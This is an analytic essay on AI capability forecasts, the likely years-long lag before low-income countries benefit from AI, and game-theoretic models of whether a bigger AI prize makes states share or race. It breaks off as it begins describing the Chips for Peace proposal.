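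Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into more useful AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to write software and solve science problems. Indexes of what finished models can do have not broken from their trends in the same way. One possible reason, a METR hypothesis reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens while they work. Since OpenAI's sample is its own code, the numbers are also weak evidence of how well a model would advise a nurse in Malawi.

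### What forecasters expect, and what they mean

Leaders of AI companies expect major advances by 2029. OpenAI said in September that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg provisionally estimates a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). His co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026).

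A broader group was more cautious. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict important events, set up a panel of more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people from the AI industry. The institute also surveyed superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

| Forecaster | What would count | Forecast |
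|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | An AI system that does AI research under human supervision | Aims for March 2028 |
| **Shane Legg** | "Minimal AGI": an agent that can do the mental tasks people can typically do | 65% before 2028 |
| **Demis Hassabis** | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years of October 2026 |
| **The institute's experts** | A "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any software engineer | On average, they expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that this had happened |

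Legg and Hassabis may disagree less than their dates suggest, because their definitions differ. Legg's requires only that a system match a typical person at most mental tasks. Hassabis proposes a much harder test of whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity. Neither definition requires the system to do physical work or be cheap enough to use in Zambia. OpenAI's date is a target that the company only partly controls, and OpenAI gives no probability of meeting it.

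The experts' figures are from 2025, before most of the results in this section, and their views may have changed since. Such estimates can move quickly. In 2022, Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answer was 2060, and a year later it was 2047.

Economists also doubt that capable AI would transform growth quickly. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues surveyed economists, AI specialists and accurate forecasters. The typical economist expected the American economy to grow by about 2.5% a year. Even for a scenario in which AI advances rapidly by 2030, the economists' median forecast was below 5%, far less than the 30% that Bayesian Investor predicts. Respondents disagreed more about how very capable AI would affect the economy than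 about when it would arrive.

Arrival dates also depend on decisions that nobody has made yet. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can monitor their models well enough. But slowing one project may not slow the company much. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power for one kind of Astra training fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

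### Slow organisations or fast takeoff

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but argue that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it leads to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

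Electricity is the classic precedent for this view. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but many owners just replaced one big steam engine with one big motor. The large productivity gains came around the 1920s, after factories had put a small motor on each machine and rearranged the floor.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Nearly all of those who answered a survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, but help with reading and writing still made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages.

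People who expect a fast takeoff, in which AI improves itself and soon becomes far more capable than people, argue that AI research doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to reorganise, because it happens inside a few companies that adopt new tools within weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that METR's report shows no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop AI research from accelerating. He says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI develops better AI by itself, less than a year away.

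The other reply is that very capable AI would be easier to adopt than today's AI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that companies would be able to use AI as a "drop-in remote worker". Such an AI could read a company's files, join its meetings and learn the job as a new employee would, so the company would not have to redesign the job around it, as it does with a chatbot.

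Mowshowitz's claim about bottlenecks is hard to check because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of them. OpenAI, which is well placed to know, expects the tasks AI can't do to take up more of its researchers' effort, and says computing power may become a tighter limit. A takeoff in 2027 is still possible, but the public evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that research has sped up.

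The argument about organisations is weakest for AI research, because AI companies have already reorganised around their agents. It is much stronger for most of the benefits countries would want to share, since even a drop-in AI worker couldn't do much for a clinic without digital records. This fits Charles Jones's warning that some of AI's risks may come sooner than its gains.

### How past forecasts turned out

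Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt hired professional forecasters to predict AI's score on a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave it an 8.6% chance. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

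More recent forecasts have also underestimated AI progress. The institute's 2025 panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

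Simple trend lines have also underestimated progress. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR first found that this horizon doubled every seven months, then that it doubled about every 3.5 months for newer models, according to *METR Time Horizons*. GPT-5's horizon was about three hours in August 2025. The seven-month trend implied about five and a half hours six months later, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12, according to figures in Understanding AI.

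Forecasts about jobs and machines in daily use have more often been too early. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. But in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road the next year. But Tesla started its service in June 2025, on a small scale in Austin and with safety monitors in the cars.

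Insiders can misjudge the pace of AI progress in both directions within a year. The Decoder reports that Pachocki called progress "surprisingly slow" around the time GPT-5.5 came out. By September 2026 he was warning that its speed was dangerous.

These cases are famous partly because the forecasters were so wrong, so they can't show how often forecasts fail. But they do suggest that anyone planning for AI that passes hard tests or does digital research should prepare for it to come earlier than the experts' median forecast, while plans for robots on farms or cures in clinics should add years to whatever a company's chief executive promises. Future tests may be less help with either kind of forecast, because AI capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

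### From an arrival date to a benefit

A recipient country needs to know when it will benefit, which depends on both the arrival date and the delay that follows. If the two are independent, the chance that a benefit exists by year T is:

P(benefit by T) = sum over each year a of P(capability arrives in a) × P(delay ≤ T − a)

Take AI that can do nearly any remote job without supervision. All the inputs below are illustrative, chosen for easy arithmetic.

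| Capability arrives in | Chance | Delay before a low-income country benefits | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 2 years | 25% |
| 2032 | 30% | 6 years | 50% |
| 2040 | 20% | 12 years | 25% |
| After 2045 or never | 20% | | |

A benefit will exist by 2030 only if the capability arrives in 2028 and the delay is two years. The chance of that is 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%.

More combinations of arrival date and delay succeed by 2035. If the capability arrives in 2028, a delay of either two or six years is short enough, and there is a 75% chance of one or the other. If it arrives in 2032, only the two-year delay is short enough, and that has a 25% chance. Each arrival date has a 30% chance, so the total probability is 0.30 × 0.75 + 0.30 × 0.25, or 30%.

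If the capabilities arrive in 2028 or 2032, every possible delay would end by 2045, but if they arrive in 2040, only the two-year delay would. The probability that the delay has ended by 2045 is therefore 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.25, or 65%.

The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The "earlier arrival" case raises the chance of arrival in 2028 to 50% and lowers the chances of 2040 and of "after 2045 or never" to 10% each. The last case keeps the original arrival dates for AI that can find a cure, then adds a delay of 9, 12 or 20 years for trials and delivery, again with chances of 25%, 50% and 25%.

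| Case | By 2030 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capability exists somewhere** | 30% | 60% | 80% |
| **Country benefits** | 7.5% | 30% | 65% |
| **Country benefits, delays half as long** | 7.5% | 52.5% | 75% |
| **Country benefits, earlier arrival** | 12.5% | 45% | 82.5% |
| **Patients receive an AI-found cure** | 0% | 0% | 45% |

With these inputs, halving the delays helps the country more by 2035 than a much higher chance of early arrival does. By 2045 the higher chance helps more, because shorter delays are no use if the capability never arrives. The zeros for cures apply only to drugs that AI has yet to find. Drugs already in trials, such as rentosertib, could arrive sooner.

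The arrival date and the delay probably aren't independent. If AI workers arrive in 2028, most countries will have had little time to prepare, so a long delay is more likely. Suppose the chances of the three delays after a 2028 arrival are 10%, 40% and 50%. The chance of a benefit by 2035 then falls from 30% to 22.5%, and the chance of one by 2030 is only 3%. Very capable AI might also shorten the delay by helping governments plan power grids or digitise their records, but officials would still have to ask for that help and pay for the work.

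## Would the benefits reach poorer countries without a sharing scheme?

The delays of 2, 6 and 12 years in the last example were invented. A sharing scheme would make little difference to most countries if the real delay were only a few months, and donors could spend the money on something else. If the delay were ten years, shortening it could do more good than most other uses of aid.

### Cheap chatbots and free weights

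Poor countries have skipped stages of technology before. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than one adult in 50 had a landline, but mobile networks reached about half of adults in the region within two decades, according to the blog Under Development. Because the same networks now carry chatbots, many new users need no new equipment.

A chatbot can be cheaper to use than the web. Björkegren and co-authors studied more than 40,000 messages from about 500 teachers in Sierra Leone. OpenAI reports that an average web page used about 2.5 megabytes of data in the study, while an AI answer used a few kilobytes. In the latest version of the paper, an AI answer was 98% cheaper than a web page.

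The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT, fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024. The price halved about every three months.

Countries can also wait for open-weight models to catch up. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days these models took to match the scores of proprietary models. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, and lists an open model that costs 30% as much as Fable 5 and scored two points lower on a popular index.

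Suppose the United States offers Zambia free use of the best public model. If an open-weight model matches it in three months, the offer gives Zambia a three-month head start, minus the time officials spend negotiating.

The real gap is probably wider than three months. According to the blog Interconnects, the index Raschka uses is somewhat unrepresentative of the frontier, and an average can hide a very poor result on one test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. These comparisons also leave out models that companies use internally but haven't released. Some of the mathematical and cryptographic results described earlier came from such models.

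Developers don't have to keep publishing weights. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. A developer might also stop releasing its best models once they earned enough money or became too dangerous. A country that relies on free weights therefore depends on a handful of companies, though it can keep the copies it already has.

Still, the objection that a sharing scheme would be redundant is mostly right for chatbots. Even if the gap doubled to six months, it would be short compared with the time a ministry takes to choose a supplier. The objection is much weaker for medicines, which have often taken years to reach poor countries, and for anything that requires a firm to buy machines or reorganise its work.

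### How a ten-year lag could arise

Formal work on this question is very new. In August 2026, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving published a model with a calculator for testing different assumptions. Björkegren and two other economists published *Will AI Growth Reach the Developing World?* that November. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) argues that poor countries will adopt productive AI about ten years late, and that even this delay would be extremely harmful if AI makes rich countries grow very fast.

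The model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as driving a truck or filing taxes. Machines do a share f of them and people do the rest:

output = (K / f)^f × (L / (1 − f))^(1 − f)

If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the stock of machines multiplies output by 2^f, where f is the share of tasks that machines do. If machines do 40% of tasks, output rises by 32%, because people still have to do the other 60%. If machines do every task, output doubles, and the extra output can pay for still more machines. Growth therefore speeds up as f rises.

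A firm gives a task to a machine when the machine becomes cheaper than a person. Coefficient Giving illustrates this with a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run, and that employers in both Seattle and Lilongwe, Malawi's capital, can buy. In Seattle it replaces a worker who costs $65,000, so the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe a worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000.

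The robot will become worth buying in Lilongwe if its price keeps falling. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, the model's technical note, derives how long this takes:

lag = halving time of machine costs × log₂(cost disadvantage)

The cost disadvantage is how many times higher the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country than in the rich one. If the disadvantage is 10-fold and machine costs halve every three years, the lag is 3 × log₂(10), or about ten years. The table shows the lag in years for other values.

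| Cost disadvantage | Costs halve every year | Costs halve every 3 years | Costs halve every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2-fold** | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| **10-fold** | 3 | 10 | 17 |
| **30-fold** | 5 | 15 | 25 |

In the example, wages in Seattle are 32.5 times those in Lilongwe, which would mean a lag of 15 years. But wage gaps exaggerate the disadvantage. Latham-Proença points out that a Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns but also process fewer accounts per year, so the cost per account differs by much less. If the robot did the work of three people in Lilongwe, the disadvantage would be about 11-fold and the lag just over ten years.

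Other costs lengthen the lag again. Interest rates are higher in poor countries, power cuts leave machines idle, and a broken robot may be out of use for weeks until a part arrives. If electricity is available only half the time, each hour of a robot's work costs up to twice as much, which adds another three years to the lag.

Past technologies give a rough check. In a 2018 paper, the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri estimated how 25 technologies had spread through 139 countries. Slow adopters got the internet about six years later than fast ones, and mobile phones about eight years later. Arrival lags have shrunk over two centuries, but the gap in how much people use a technology once it arrives has grown. On average, countries outside the West use the technologies less than half as intensively as Western countries. Latham-Proença adds a few years for this lower use to an arrival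 lag of six to eight years, which gives ten years.

### What the model predicts

Coefficient Giving's central scenario covers the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China, whose average income is now $4,200. Automation in the leading economies takes 15 years to complete, and the other countries follow ten years behind. The 18% annual growth rate under full automation comes from Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios.

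At the end of 25 years, incomes in the lagging countries are about one fifth of what they would have been with no lag. The arithmetic is simple once automation is complete. AI then adds 16 percentage points to growth, up from 2%, and a country that is ten years late has missed ten years of that extra growth:

income without lag / income with lag = e^(0.16 × 10) = 4.95

The same equations imply that average income in the lagging countries would rise to about $22,000, more than five times today's level. That is about one fifth of the roughly $108,000 it would reach with no lag, but well above the roughly $7,800 it would reach without AI.

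Adopting AI one year sooner would be worth about $42.6 trillion in today's money to poorer countries, or more than a third of the world's annual output. That is nearly $8,000 for each person in these countries. Coefficient Giving converts income gains into lives saved so that it can compare different grants, and it equates the gain from that year with saving 115 million lives.

Latham-Proença warns that the central number is too fragile to take literally. But even if the scenario has only a 5% chance of being right, gaining one year would be worth about $2 trillion on average, around ten times what governments spend on foreign aid in a year. The calculation does not show whether anyone knows how to gain that year.

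### Which assumptions matter most

The results depend most on how much AI speeds up growth. The next table changes one assumption at a time and shows income in the lagging countries when the gap stops widening, as a share of what it would be with no lag. The last row uses Jones and Tonetti's assumption that a third of the economy is work that people can do on a computer.

| Assumption | Growth once automation ends | Income as a share of the no-lag level |
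|---|---|---|
| **Central scenario** | 18% | 20% |
| **Lag of 5 years instead of 10** | 18% | 45% |
| **Full automation brings only 10% growth** | 10% | 45% |
| **Machines take over 75% of today's human tasks** | 12.1% | 36% |
| **Machines take over 50%** | 7.7% | 57% |
| **Machines take over a third** | 5.4% | 71% |

Most economists expect much less growth than 18%. If AI added only half a percentage point to annual growth, countries ten years behind would lose about 5% of their income. That loss is still worth avoiding, but ordinary improvements to schools or roads might raise incomes by as much.

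The central scenario also requires robots that can do nearly all physical work, from cooking to construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that without them the case becomes much less important. Growth would level off sooner, and countries with many young workers could specialise in goods that still needed manual labour. This is the weakest assumption in the model, because today's robots are far from replacing those workers. The central scenario is worth taking seriously if one expects capable robots within 15 years, but the bottom rows of the table are more relevant if one expects only better software.

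Software would also spread faster than robots. If the price of a given level of AI keeps halving every three months, the formula gives a lag of only about ten months for a country with a 10-fold disadvantage. An AI adviser might therefore pay for itself in Lilongwe within a year of doing so in Seattle. The lag would be much longer for a bricklaying robot, so a single figure for the whole economy is misleading.

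Another problem is that a fast takeoff would tend to shorten the lag. If machine costs fell twice as fast, both the lag and the time that automation takes in rich countries would halve. Latham-Proença acknowledges this tension. Under the formula, a country would face both a fast takeoff and a long lag only if its cost disadvantage were also much larger.

A less obvious weakness is that low wages cause much of the lag, and no donor should try to remove that part. Suppose labour costs a fifth as much per unit of work in a poor country as in a rich one, and machines cost twice as much to run. Machines are then at a 10-fold disadvantage, with cheap labour accounting for seven of the ten years of lag and expensive machines for three. A donor could remove the three years by paying for reliable power and cheap loans. To remove the other seven, it would have to subsidise robots until they cost less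 than the workers they replace. In Lilongwe, that would mean spending $48,000 a year to displace a worker paid $2,000.

No sharing scheme could therefore achieve the model's no-lag scenario by itself. This criticism applies less to the value of gaining a single year, since a scheme could plausibly gain poorer countries a year by making machines cheaper to use.

The lag could also last longer than ten years, or never end. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's post, objects that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies such as electricity. Average income in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. If robots keep countries from escaping poverty through exports, even fewer may catch up.

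In the model, both groups grow at the same rate after 25 years, so the gap between them stays the same. It would close if growth then came mainly from ideas that poor countries could copy for free. Coefficient Giving doubts this will happen by default, because it expects AI's gains during the transition to come from machines that somebody has to buy and ship. Its case for doubt would be weaker if automated research produced better designs that local factories could use.

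### The World Bank, the UNDP and the IMF

International organisations consider much shorter time frames and expect AI to have much smaller effects. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is hopeful and recommends "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones where power and internet access are poor. The Bank thinks countries don't need to build huge models of their own, but they do have to adapt the AI tools they import to local languages, data and institutions.

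The World Bank estimates that AI could meaningfully raise productivity in 16.2% of jobs in developing economies, according to EconoTimes' *World Bank Says Local Readiness Will Shape AI Gains in Developing Economies* (2026). If those workers currently produce as much as the average worker, and AI made them a hypothetical 30% more productive, total output would rise by about 5%.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reaches a similar estimate by a different method. In its high-adoption scenario for sub-Saharan Africa, which Coefficient Giving cites, AI adds about 4% to output over ten years. In Coefficient Giving's own model, immediate adoption would add about 40% over the same period, while a ten-year lag would add nothing. The zero estimate is probably too pessimistic, since people in poor countries already use AI at work, but a 40% gain would require automation on a scale that the IMF does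 not assume.

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) is more pessimistic than the World Bank. In *The Next Great Divergence*, a December 2025 report, it warned that AI could start a new era of rising inequality between countries, after decades of narrowing. Both organisations can be right, because AI could make poorer countries better off while widening the gap. For example, this would happen if AI raised incomes by 5% in Malawi and 20% in the United States.

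Most of the evidence supports the UNDP's view of the gap. Rich countries have more of the office work that AI does well. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) combined data on jobs in 141 countries with estimates of how much AI could affect each occupation, and found that Europe and Central Asia were 50% more exposed than sub-Saharan Africa. Exposure can mean losing a job as well as doing it better, but Murugan's measure also predicts which countries use AI more. The BIS, a bank for central banks, also expects advanced economies to benefit more, because sectors such as finance and advanced manufacturing make up more of their output.

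In *The Global Impact of AI*, a 2025 IMF working paper, Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues estimated that AI could raise growth in advanced economies more than twice as much as in low-income countries. They found that improving access and preparedness in poorer countries would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

Some countries could also lose income without adopting any AI. Murugan finds that Tajikistan's own economy has below-average exposure to AI, but money sent home by workers in Russia equals 37% of Tajikistan's output. If AI replaced those workers, their families would lose this income even if Tajikistan had good access to chatbots.

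### Access or complements

Whether a country needs a sharing scheme depends mostly on what is stopping it from using AI. If the obstacle is access, the market is already removing it, and a donor could at most pay for the poorest users until prices fall further. But cheaper models won't provide the other things a country may lack for using AI, such as electricity or trained staff.

The evidence suggests that a lack of complements to AI, such as trained staff, is a bigger obstacle than a lack of access to it. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) estimates which tasks existing technology could automate in different countries. In low-income countries, ordinary software that follows fixed rules would be enough for more than half of these tasks. AI plays a significant part in only about 35%, compared with over 70% in the richest countries. Firms in poor countries have been able to buy rule-based software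 for decades. If a wholesaler still keeps its stock list in a notebook instead of a spreadsheet, the reason is probably not a lack of access to the latest AI model. Its staff may not have the training, or a clerk with a notebook may be cheaper.

In *AI and the global productivity divide*, Chaar, Filippucci and colleagues also list weak digital infrastructure as a barrier to AI in poorer countries. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* adds shortcomings in electricity, data, skills, management and institutions. Donors were paying to improve most of these long before AI, with mixed results, so calling this work benefit sharing won't make it easy.

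AI could supply some of the missing complements itself. Coefficient Giving considers a chemical plant in Nigeria that can't find enough chemical engineers. An AI system might do much of their work, which could let the plant open years earlier, but it can't supply the plant's electricity.

For robots and other machines, money may be the largest obstacle. Proenca, who developed the lag model, argues in a follow-up, *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (2026), that poor countries should try to own as many AI-enhanced machines as they can, since the owners will receive most of the income. In *Six takes on AI and global development*, Tadepalli (2026) agrees and considers finance the most important barrier to importing such machines, which include self-driving tractors and crop-spraying drones.

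The lag formula gives a rough estimate of how much sooner firms could buy machines if loans were cheaper. Suppose a $100,000 machine lasts ten years. A firm that borrows at 15% interest pays about $19,900 a year for it, while one that borrows at 5% pays about $13,000. If machine costs halve every three years, the cheaper loan lets a firm buy the machine almost two years sooner. But the loan is only worth making if the machine will run, which again depends on power and repairs.

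Before asking for help, a government can test whether its clinics lack only access to AI or also the records and staff to use it well. It could give 100 clinics free use of a strong AI model, and give another 100 the same model plus digital records and a trained technician. If patients do equally well in both groups, the country needs only cheap access, which it will probably get without a treaty. If patients improve only in the second group, the government should ask donors for records and technicians, and buy the AI itself.

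## Does a bigger prize make states more willing to share or more eager to race?

A frontier state might pay for another country's technicians and digital records out of generosity or for its own safety. A country that expects a good income from AI, whoever builds it, has less reason to rush to build it first. Some researchers think this argument gets stronger as the gains from AI grow, but larger gains also give countries more reason to fight over them.

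### The case for splitting a huge gain

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argues that states should fight less over AI's gains if those gains are enormous. The title refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Suppose two parties each start with half of the world's resources. If the total grows by 50% and one party takes 90% of it, the other has less than a third of what it started with. If the total grows 1,000-fold and one party takes 90%, the other is still 200 times as rich as before.

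A party also gains little extra by taking the larger share when the expansion is large. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, so each doubling of income is worth the same. After a 50% expansion, a party that settles for half of the total gets only 41% of the benefit it would get from taking 90%. After a 1,000-fold expansion, it gets 92%. In the second case, settling for half would be the better choice if trying to take 90% had even an 8% chance of failing and leaving the party where it started.

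Drexler admits in a later article, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that a logarithm is a poor model of how people value wealth over such a range. Most people would care much more about doubling an income of $100,000 than about doubling one of $100 million. This helps the argument, because it makes the last part of a huge fortune worth even less. The article is less reassuring about power, since a state that wants to dominate others may not be content with being rich. Drexler thinks strong defences could keep unequal states safe from each other, but leaves open how to build them.

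A simpler example shows how much the size of the prize matters. Two equal states each have an income of 1. If they race, each has an even chance of winning. The winner's income rises to G and the loser's stays at 1. If they share, each gets (1 + G) / 2. With logarithmic utility:

advantage of sharing = ln((1 + G) / 2) − ½ × ln(G)

The third column of the table shows the certain income that a state would find exactly as good as the race. The last column adds a 10% chance that racing causes a disaster, which cuts both incomes to 0.1.

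| G | Income from sharing | Certain income as good as racing | Advantage of sharing | Advantage with a 10% chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| **10** | 5.5 | 3.2 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| **100** | 50.5 | 10 | 1.62 | 2.08 |
| **1,000** | 500.5 | 31.6 | 2.76 | 3.34 |

With the smallest prize, sharing is barely better than racing. At G = 100, it is as good as having five times the income.

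The result depends on what the state values. If every extra dollar is worth the same to it (linear utility), sharing has no advantage over racing at any G, because both pay (1 + G) / 2 on average. Once the 10% chance of disaster is included, sharing beats racing by 0.14 at G = 2 and by 5.04 at G = 100, measured in units of today's income.

A state that cares only about its relative position is harder to persuade to share. Suppose it wants the largest possible fraction of the two states' combined income. Sharing gives it half, and so does an even race, on average. A disaster that hits both states equally also leaves it with half, so the risk of one doesn't deter it. If it thinks it has a 60% chance of winning, it will race.

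Real rivals are also unequal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that the incentive to sign an agreement may depend heavily on this gap. If both states have logarithmic utility and the leader is 90% sure of winning a prize of G = 100, the leader would refuse an equal split, because it values racing as much as a certain income of 63. The laggard would accept anything above 1.6. The states have 101 to divide, so about 36 is left to bargain over. At G = 2 they have 3 to divide and their minimum demands add up to 2.94, which leaves only 0.06. A bigger prize therefore leaves much more room for a deal, but probably not for an equal one.

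### How a race becomes dangerous

In that example, the chance of disaster was fixed. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the racers choose how much risk to take. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of care, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus care wins. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster.

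The model has two more important numbers. The first, µ, is the highest skill a team can have, so skill matters more relative to cutting corners when µ is high. The second is enmity, e, which measures how much a team minds losing. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's skill, including its own:

chance of disaster = 1 − µ / (e × n), or zero if µ is at least e × n

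The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1.

| Teams | What they know | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two** | Nobody's skill | 50% | 0% |
| **Two** | Everybody's skill | 67% | 42% |
| **Five** | Nobody's skill | 80% | 60% |
| **Five** | Everybody's skill | 83% | 67% |

These races are more dangerous when teams know about each other's progress, because a leader who sees a rival close behind will cut corners on safety to stay ahead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing technology or merging teams.

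The size of the prize affects enmity. In the two-state example, with an income of 0.1 after a disaster:

e = ln(G) / (ln(G) − ln(0.1))

This gives an enmity of 0.23 at G = 2 and 0.67 at G = 100. If µ is 1 and neither state knows its own skill or its rival's, the chance of disaster is zero with the smaller prize and 25% with the larger one. But if the winner of the larger prize gives the loser a fifth of the gain, enmity drops to 0.20 and the chance of disaster returns to zero. A bigger prize makes racing more dangerous if the loser gets none of it, but even a modest share can remove much of the danger, provided the racers believe that the winner will share the gain.

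Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI decides the whole outcome and that the teams race only once, so nobody can punish a careless rival. These assumptions fit some capabilities better than others. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Automated research could create such a race, since a laboratory with a small lead might use its AI to extend it. A race to cure malaria would be much safer, because the loser could use the winner's drug.

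### When sharing draws a laggard into the race

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states that learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy what it has. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning but also the highest risk of a disaster for both. If it waits, it may learn to deploy the technology safely, but its rival may win first. Both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

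Under certain conditions, the danger depends on e × w, where e is enmity and w is roughly the chance that the laggard's less advanced technology works if deployed immediately.

- If e × w is low, both states wait until the technology is safe.
- If it is in the middle, the laggard waits while it is behind but takes some risk once it catches up. Helping it catch up therefore makes a disaster more likely.
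- If it is high, the laggard gambles even from behind. Helping it catch up makes a disaster less likely, because it can then get the same performance more safely.

Britain would be unlikely to cut corners on safety to beat the United States to a new weapon, but Russia might. Stafford and colleagues warn that openness could greatly increase the risk by allowing laggards who had no chance of winning to compete.

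This is mainly an argument against sharing know-how, which raises w. Cures and income leave w largely unchanged and may lower e, because they make losing the race less painful. Cash is a partial exception, since a government can spend it on chips. So the two race models conflict less than they seem to over benefit sharing. They do give real reason for caution about power sharing, which strengthens the recipient relative to the giver.

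Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of the paper's examples, with enmity at 0.3, both states deploy their riskiest version whenever the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%, and neither does when it is above about 20%. A discovery that cut the chance per attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

A leader can also share technology to keep a laggard out of the race. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a deal in which the laggard stops its own research. In return, the leader hands over one older discovery each time it makes a new one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side cheats, the race resumes.

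In one high-stakes example from Stafford and Trager, the sharing deal works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, the laggard would rather try to win, and if it is three behind, the leader no longer fears it enough to share. When Stafford and Trager reduce the harm from losing to a quarter of its original level, the deal fails whatever the gap, because the leader would rather race than give anything away. A bigger prize makes sharing possible in this example because the leader has more to lose.

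The high-stakes result also requires ordinary discoveries to be frequent enough and only moderately valuable, because neither side will give up the race if they are too valuable. It must also be likely that the decisive breakthrough is many discoveries away, so that the laggard can expect to receive technology for a long time. If automated research is only a couple of years away, as some AI companies expect, the breakthrough may be too close for such a deal.

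The model's real-world precedent is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted it as a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb objected, and from 1967 the superpowers added guarantees of access to civilian nuclear technology. They had reason to concede, since several of those countries could have built a bomb within a decade. About 40 countries have been able to build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. Stafford and Trager acknowledge that alliances also helped prevent proliferation, and that some studies find civilian nuclear aid made weapons programmes more likely.

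### Benefits in return for safety rules

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes a similar bargain for AI. Member states would make three commitments:

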